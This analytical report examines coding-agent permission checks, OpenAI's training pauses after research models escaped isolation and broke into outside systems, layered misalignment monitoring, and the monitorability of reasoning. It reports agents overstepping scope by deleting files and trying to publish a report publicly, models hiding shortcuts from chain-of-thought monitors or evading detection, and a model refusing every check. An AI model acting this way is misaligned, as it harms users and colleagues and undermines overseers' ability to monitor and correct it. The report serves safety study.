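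Losing a company's database could easily be 7,800 times as bad as a delay of a few seconds. If that comparison were all that mattered, Anthropic should drop the slower check. But frequent false blocks would also bring back the prompts and the approval fatigue that auto mode was meant to fix.

### False blocks in long tasks

Suppose a long task has 200 checked actions, all harmless, and errors are independent. With both checks, the chance of no false blocks is about 45% (0.996²⁰⁰). With the fast check alone, it is about one in 50 million (0.915²⁰⁰).

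At the lower false-block rate of 0.4%, a task has 0.8 false blocks on average, so more than half of these tasks would fail if every block ended the task. Auto mode avoids this by letting the agent try another route, and each false block usually leads to one retry. If the agent found another route nine times out of ten, about 92% of tasks would finish without help. At 8.5%, a task would have 17 false blocks on average, and about a quarter of tasks would reach the limit of 20 and return to the user.

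In practice, errors probably cluster in unusual projects, so more than 45% of long tasks would have no false block and a few would have many. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and some of those blocks must have been correct. Even if all of them were false, a false-block rate of 0.4% per action would produce that result in sessions of about 26 checked actions. Either Gusto's typical session is much shorter than 200 actions, or false blocks are rarer or more clustered there than the calculation assumes.

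An agent's workaround can also be worse than the original action. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Each new attempt has to pass the same checks, and the limits on repeated blocks stop an agent that keeps trying.

### People and the classifier compared

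The most striking evidence for auto mode comes from a study that Anthropic commissioned from a research vendor. The vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

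The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, and the other 110 got past both.

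These figures may not apply directly to working developers. The testers had less reason to read carefully because their own projects and data were not at risk, and they may have wanted to finish quickly. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect which testers worked through the most prompts, since fast, careless testers would reach 50 sooner. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

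The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier for a classifier to catch than the overeager actions in the March test, where the harm depended on what the user had meant. The study counted only misses, so the result is impressive only if the false positive rate was also low. Anthropic's August article gives no newer figure for that rate than the 0.4% from March.

Still, the gap is so wide that even a large error would not close it. If developers in their own projects caught such commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch about 41% of them, less than half the share that auto mode caught.

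Anthropic also paid for outside tests of deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of the attacks with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a set Anthropic never saw. In that set, it caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

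Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in web content, and no attempt succeeded against auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode adds protection, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approval checks. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average.

### Harm and output in real use

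Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allow the company to analyze their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

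These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs overall. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems.

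Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into a project. Vorwerck adds that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. The longer stretches of work are a direct effect of removing prompts, but the extra pull requests may not be, because keen users of agents probably adopt auto mode sooner and would have produced more code anyway. Someone also has to review the extra pull requests, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write.

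Anthropic ran or paid for all of these comparisons, and it earns more when agents work longer. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Anthropic published enough detail for readers to see several of the weaknesses. But outside researchers found much higher miss rates when they chose the tasks themselves.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four kinds of routine work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some requests named an exact target, while others were as vague as a remark that a stale job "could use attention". Alongside the items the agent was allowed to change were very similar ones it was not allowed to change, such as a colleague's job for the same ticket. An answer key listed the permitted targets for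 each request.

The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were off-limits. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. In 51 of these misses, the agent had edited files inside the project, which auto mode does not check. Auto mode's classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%, an increase of four tasks.

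The result is consistent with the 17% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic's cases came from its employees' ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately made permitted and forbidden targets hard to tell apart. Their rate is a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in a typical session, but it is a warning for anyone who gives an agent vague instructions on a shared system.

### Rules that nobody stated

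*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for the high miss rates. It reports results for the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 off-limits actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). Codex missed 93% of off-limits actions and Qwen Code missed 80%, so the problem is not specific to Anthropic.

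Across the three products, 132 of the 143 off-limits actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request did not say so. This finding makes it hard to accept Ji and colleagues' description of their answer key as a mechanical application of each request's limits. A miss in these cases mostly means that the checker failed to guess an unstated rule. But real users also leave rules unstated, and their colleagues still lose files when an agent breaks those rules.

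Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated its limits, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files in the test environment. They had each product judge the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Off-limits actions missed, original request | Off-limits actions missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
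|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates for Claude Code are rough because the checker's decisions vary. On the same 24 actions with the original requests, it missed 13 in the first test and 10 and 16 in two repeat tests. But the improvement is far larger than this variation. Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which changing the classifier's threshold could not have done.

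The added sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents attempted an off-limits action in 384 runs, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar effect with the approval checks off. Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it could touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that passage. In one test, Claude Code deleted the only copy of a live system's passwords after a casual request to tidy a folder.

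A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, the misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because Opus 5.5 refused every request to do the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another test, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, so the model's tendency to refuse, itself a safeguard, made the checker much less useful.

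Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were always complete and correct. Users will forget some limits and get others wrong, and nobody has tested how well the checkers work when that happens.

### Checking what a command does

Stating the limits doesn't help if the checker can't tell what a command will do. The same cleanup command might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script it calls. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access. Caper then shows a checker the files that changed and what the command tried to send, and undoes the changes if the checker blocks the command.

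Caper was tested inside Claude Code on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode's own classifier, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With Caper in its place, 6.9% did, and false blocks on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. The agent and the checker were models from other companies. Auto mode may do better with Anthropic's own models, but this limitation applied to both systems.

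The extra work added about half a second to each allowed command in Caper's standard version. A bigger limitation is that Caper can undo changes to files but not a message already sent from the computer, so it cuts off the network. Many real tasks need the network, so a company would have to decide which connections to allow.

### Auto mode as the default

In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise turn off the prompts. For someone who carefully checked every action, it was "arguably a regression". In August the company made it the default on its individual and team plans, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it later became the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic now relied on evidence that few people check actions carefully.

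For everyday coding, the change was probably right. The old safeguard interrupted everyone and, in the tester study, stopped about one dangerous command in seven. The new default is worse for the careful minority who keep it without realizing that it is less strict than their own review, and for colleagues whose jobs and files are on the same systems. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

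Human attention may be more valuable before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read a question when there is something to decide, though plans probably also need correcting more often than single commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. An agent could then ask which files it may delete and which systems it may touch, and the answer would inform every later check. Yang and colleagues' results suggest this could reduce both misses and false blocks, but the study did not measure how often an agent would need to ask. If it asked too often, users might start answering these questions without reading them too.

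## Monitoring and training pauses at OpenAI around GPT-6 Astra

Claude Code's checks guard against an agent going too far on a programmer's computer. In 2026 OpenAI had the same problem on its own research computers, where models in training take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews, often before their safety training is finished. Between July and November, it twice paused training of some of its best models, cut frontier training off from the live internet, and set AI systems to monitor almost everything these models did.

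### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards because testing a model that refuses to attack shows little about its ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted this model.

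OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the break-in. This offers customers some reassurance, but a developer can't fully measure a dangerous capability while those safeguards are on. Tests without them therefore need stronger isolation than ordinary use does.

OpenAI first stopped all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a restricted way to execute code, then went through the workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This pause included some of Astra's training.

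OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a separate suspension. The company had paused staff access to a model trained for long tasks because the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught before internal use.

### Astra reaches the "Critical" level

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a "High" model before release, and for a "Critical" model during development as well, whether or not the company plans to release it. The rating therefore shifted much of the burden of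 safeguards from customers to OpenAI's own researchers.

When OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was doing smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behavior. Many other Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

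The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, partly because Astra had built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

### The second pause

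On 20 September, a research model got out of its training environment while practising a search task on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filter and sent a question to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took a further two and a half hours to end the run by hand.

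OpenAI had justified the run with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening the model's isolation, but the model still reached the internet, and monitoring detected it.

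OpenAI stopped the affected run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had verified the fix and tested the system again by attacking it. OpenAI says the pause in training and evaluation lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It did not resume the run of the model that got out. It planned to start a new run with better alignment training, so at least some of the computing power used for the old one was wasted.

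On 18 November OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) lists the changes in detail. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, behind two independent layers of blocking, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

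The rules also include a faster way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It operates on the servers that run the models, so it can stop a model even if a researcher's program lacks a working off switch.

The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to detect a problem. In September, about 168 minutes passed between the escape and the manual stop. If someone had used Control Room as soon as they saw the alert, the run would have ended under 19 minutes after the escape, with nearly all of that time spent on detection. The August rules allow longer. The target is an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, and staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

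This default makes sense under the blocking rule because a false alarm leaves some expensive chips idle for a while, whereas a missed break-in can damage other companies. Control Room also stops frontier research models if it fails itself, so a software fault in the safeguard can pause research. OpenAI has not published how often either kind of unnecessary stop happens.

*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the ban in October. Models trained offline may learn to search and use websites more slowly, because a stored copy of the web goes out of date and doesn't respond to what a model types unless someone builds a simulation. OpenAI has not published measurements of this effect, and good simulations could make it small.

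### How much progress did the pauses cost?

The evaluator METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If a two-week pause stopped all progress, the developer would lose 14/110, or about 0.13, of a doubling. Since 2^0.13 is about 1.09, the model could have handled tasks about 9% longer without the pause, for example nearly eleven hours instead of ten. This is a rough upper bound on the capability lost to the pause.

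The same calculation works for the other delays:

| Period in which all progress is assumed to stop | Days | Doublings lost | Task length without the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause | 14 | 0.13 | 9% longer |
| Second pause | 11 | 0.10 | 7% longer |
| Both pauses | 25 | 0.23 | 17% longer |
| 5 July to 28 August | 54 | 0.49 | 41% longer |

The last row shows the time from the day OpenAI began its security response to the day the large run restarted, which is the longest the break-in could have delayed that run. It is far too high an estimate of lost progress, because most other work resumed much earlier.

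Even the 9% is probably too high. The first pause covered reinforcement learning on certain models, and researchers could still analyze earlier results, prepare data and plan the next run. Some of that work was needed anyway, so OpenAI could make up part of the lost time later. The trend also describes the whole industry, and other companies kept training, so the best model available anywhere was delayed less than OpenAI's best model.

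The commercial cost could be larger than 9%, for the same reason. Suppose a new model would lead the market for 90 days before a rival overtakes it, and the rival's release date does not change. A two-week delay then removes 14 of those days, or 16% of the time the model has to attract customers as the best available. Some customers who choose a rival during the delay will not come back. The company also keeps paying for staff and computers.

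Repeated pauses would slow progress permanently rather than set it back once. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) notes that the September pause was the second in three months and that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. If OpenAI stopped completely for two weeks every quarter, its doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 4.3.

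OpenAI may be able to avoid some emergency stops by asking for more evidence before a run starts or continues. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run can continue. Writing and checking these documents also takes time, but a company can plan for that and use its chips for other work in the meantime. The September run shows the limit of this approach, since it already had a safety case, but one of the main assumptions in that case was false.

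### Layers of monitoring

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored its frontier reinforcement learning runs and staff use of its frontier models, but not every training run and evaluation in which a model used tools. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it had extended monitoring to every use of tools.

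The system works in stages, like Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them:

1. Probes read the model's internal activity at every token and pass on anything that might be a problem.
2. A reviewing model takes a closer look.
3. An investigative agent examines the cases that still look suspicious.
4. A further automated investigation follows.
5. People decide how to respond.

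The later stages check the model's written reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions for unauthorized access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, though this varies a lot between workloads. Anthropic's two-stage filter against weapons questions added only about 1%. OpenAI has not published a breakdown, but the design suggests that its system needs more computing power because a monitor has to read much more to judge an agent's behavior. A dangerous question is often recognizable from one exchange, while an agent's theft of data may consist of 50 steps that each look harmless.

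The overhead is the sum, over all the layers, of the share of activity that a layer examines times the cost of examining it. These invented figures produce a total of about 20%:

| Layer | Share of activity examined | Cost of examining it, relative to producing it | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Reviewing model | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Investigating agents | 1% | 500% | 5% |

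In this example the probes add almost no overhead, and most of it comes from the reviewing model. If the probes forwarded 15% of activity to the reviewing model instead of 30%, the overhead would fall to 12.6%, assuming the investigators' share stayed the same. But any misbehavior in the 15% no longer forwarded would go unnoticed. More accurate probes could reduce the overhead without missing more misbehavior.

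The 20% applies only to the computing power used to produce the model's actions. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power to update the model's parameters. If producing the actions takes two thirds of the computing power in a run, monitoring adds about 13% to the total.

Monitoring may still reduce a company's output more than the pauses, though a pause is easier to notice because everything stops at once. As an upper bound, if all of a company's computing power goes to monitored models and it cannot buy more, a 20% overhead cuts the work it gets done to 1/1.2, or 83%. The lost sixth equals a complete stop for 61 days a year, compared with 25 days for both of OpenAI's pauses.

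When Leike worked at OpenAI, he thought an alignment tax of 10% could be prohibitive in a competitive market. OpenAI has since accepted about twice that for part of its work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register the company would not pass the cost directly to customers. It could still affect them indirectly, for example through lower usage limits or fewer experiments on the next model.

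The benefit is harder to measure, but the incidents of 2026 give some idea of it. OpenAI's monitors caught the September escape within 15 minutes. In July, the company began its security response only after agents had broken into another company. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June and that OpenAI notified the authorities in September, though the company may have known about the bypass for part of that time. If the off switch works, detecting an incident within minutes instead of days or weeks gives people a chance to intervene before much harm occurs.

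### Legitimate work that the monitor stops

OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically stop activity that might be unauthorized. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for this monitoring but gives no percentage.

Astra's safeguards can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. OpenAI warned before the release that the affected work would include defensive cybersecurity, some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and long-running agents. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

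If the monitor for unauthorized actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, the task stops. Often nobody is available to review the action, because the software may be running overnight or serving a customer who doesn't know about Astra.

Long tasks are the most likely to be stopped by mistake. If the monitor wrongly stopped 0.5% of running tasks each hour, a one-hour task would have a 0.5% chance of being stopped, and a 20-hour task would have a chance of nearly 10% (1 − 0.995²⁰). If the longer task were stopped, it would be about halfway through on average, so the developer would lose around ten hours of work unless the software had saved its progress. OpenAI has not published the real rate, and customers would need it to decide which tasks to give to Astra.

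Asking the user avoids this waste but may provide less protection. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, and paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Requests from Astra's monitor should be rarer and more likely to concern a real problem, so users may read them more carefully, unless false alarms become frequent.

### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

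These monitors work better if a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

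Researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real motives (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to minimize the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

Keeping a model's reasoning honest means giving up an obvious training method, penalizing the model when it writes that it plans to take a forbidden shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized such statements, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would look like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning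 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer with this policy must find shortcuts by checking the model's actions and results, which is slower and more expensive than searching the reasoning for admissions. The developer must also accept that the reasoning will sometimes contain plans it would prefer the model not to have. The result comes from a single accidental run rather than a controlled experiment, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

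Developers can also use more computing power to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers compared models of different sizes and reasoning lengths, and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power in total. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax".

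Suppose a large model needs 1,000 tokens for a task at 10 units each, and a smaller one needs 3,500 tokens at 4 units each. The smaller model costs 14,000 units instead of 10,000, so the tax is 40%. If monitoring then adds 20%, the total is 16,800 units, or 68% more than the large model without monitoring. The user also waits longer if the smaller model generates tokens less than 3.5 times as fast as the large one.

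The researchers also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale they could test. Astra is a reason not to rely on that finding, because OpenAI reports that its reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

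On the other hand, Astra seems to misbehave less than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI put both models in a simulated hacking test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior.

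The hacking test is better evidence than the flags because it measures what the models did. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning will raise fewer flags if the model misbehaves less, but also if it writes less about its misbehavior. If Astra misbehaves half as often, the monitor could miss up to twice the share of cases without leaving more undetected. For example, a 10% miss rate on ten cases and a 20% miss rate on five both leave one undetected. OpenAI has not published the two miss rates needed to tell whether the number of undetected cases went up.

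A developer could withhold a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, or accept the monitorability tax and offer a smaller model. OpenAI released Astra and said it would keep investigating. Users got a more capable model and, judging by the hacking test, a better-behaved one, but monitoring became somewhat less reliable just as the company was spending much more on it.

### Anthropic's decision not to pause

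In August, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, saw no need for a pause and considered its existing safeguards sufficient.

The two companies' situations differed in some respects. OpenAI's agents had broken out through an unknown flaw in its own systems, and it could not be sure its other training runs were secure until it had rebuilt parts of those systems. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organizations during tests, but according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. A company can correct such an error without stopping its training.

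However, Anthropic also found that its models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Correcting the configuration does not fix this behavior, so the case for continuing depends on how well the company's other safeguards would contain it. OpenAI's experience in September is a reason for caution, because a model still reached the internet after the company had paused, strengthened its isolation and written a safety case.

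Anthropic also had a commercial reason to continue, since a company that keeps training gains on a rival that pauses. A joint pause would remove much of this advantage, and by late September the heads of both companies had called for the industry to slow down. But TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing the idea. President Trump, whose government could have given the companies legal protection, told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

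## Release rules and early access for defenders

When Anthropic decided in August 2026 not to pause, it had already given up its 2023 promise to stop training whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. That promise put safeguards ahead of capability. Anthropic has also tried to get dangerous capabilities to defenders before attackers have them, on the assumption that those capabilities will arrive anyway.

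### The 2023 promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It rated a chess program level 1 and Claude 2, then its newest model, level 2, because Claude 2 showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to add much risk. A level 3 model would either make a catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already do, or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

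Level 3 required security against theft before Anthropic trained a model at that level, and strong protection against misuse before anyone used it. If these measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

To stop in time, the company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as extra chips. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the danger. For example, if a model at 1 unit of effective computing power falls just short of triggering the warning, the danger starts at about 6 units, and the next test, at 4 units, gives the warning in time. The policy's main weakness turned out to be that it depended on knowing where the danger starts.

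The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote ruled out the excuse that rivals' models were just as dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that the second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

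### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

The policy did affect what Anthropic built. Karnofsky (2026), who led the 2026 rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that researchers prioritized the first Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. He is unsure whether this protection was worth the effort, but believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without the policy. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

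Anthropic found the thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models came to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available before such studies could finish. Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade rivals or governments to act.

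The higher levels also looked unreachable. They implied a need to protect models from theft by the most capable states, which a report by the research organization RAND calls "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could then comply only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar.

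A penalty this large also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold. Karnofsky wanted to be able to describe the risk honestly without triggering what he saw as dire consequences. That incentive is a good argument against letting a company judge its own models, but an outside judge could solve the problem and keep the pause.

Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that this had not yet happened, but calls it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

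### The February 2026 version

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as those of level 3 even if its rivals do not. Protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. It grades itself on the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as binding. The Risk Reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. In each report, the company must explain why it went ahead despite the risks, which the old policy did not require in this form.

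Three further commitments depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
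| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large top-tier research teams in sensitive fields. None of the commitments requires a delay when several companies are closely matched and some have weak safeguards, which is when a race is most dangerous. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

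OpenAI has a similar exception. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it provides little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards.

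### A game between two developers

A simple game shows why two developers might both cut safeguards even though both would be better off keeping them. Suppose they share a market worth 10. If they make the same choice, each earns 5. If only one cuts its safeguards, its model is more useful and arrives sooner, so it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Safeguards cost 1. Each developer that cuts them also causes accidents and lost trust that cost both companies 2. The table gives A's result first, then B's:

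| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 4, 4 | −1, 6 |
| **A cuts safeguards** | 6, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A does better by cutting its own, because it gets 6 instead of 4. If B cuts, A still does better by cutting, because it gets 1 instead of −1. B faces the same choice, so both cut and get 1 each, though they would get 4 each if both kept their safeguards.

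Let *m* be the revenue that a developer gains by cutting, *k* the cost it saves, and *h* the resulting harm that it suffers itself. Cutting pays when

*m* + *k* > *h*.

Here *m* is 3, *k* is 1 and *h* is 2, so cutting raises a developer's result by 2. The formula leaves out harm to everyone else, so neither company's calculation would change even if an accident caused the public a harm of 1,000.

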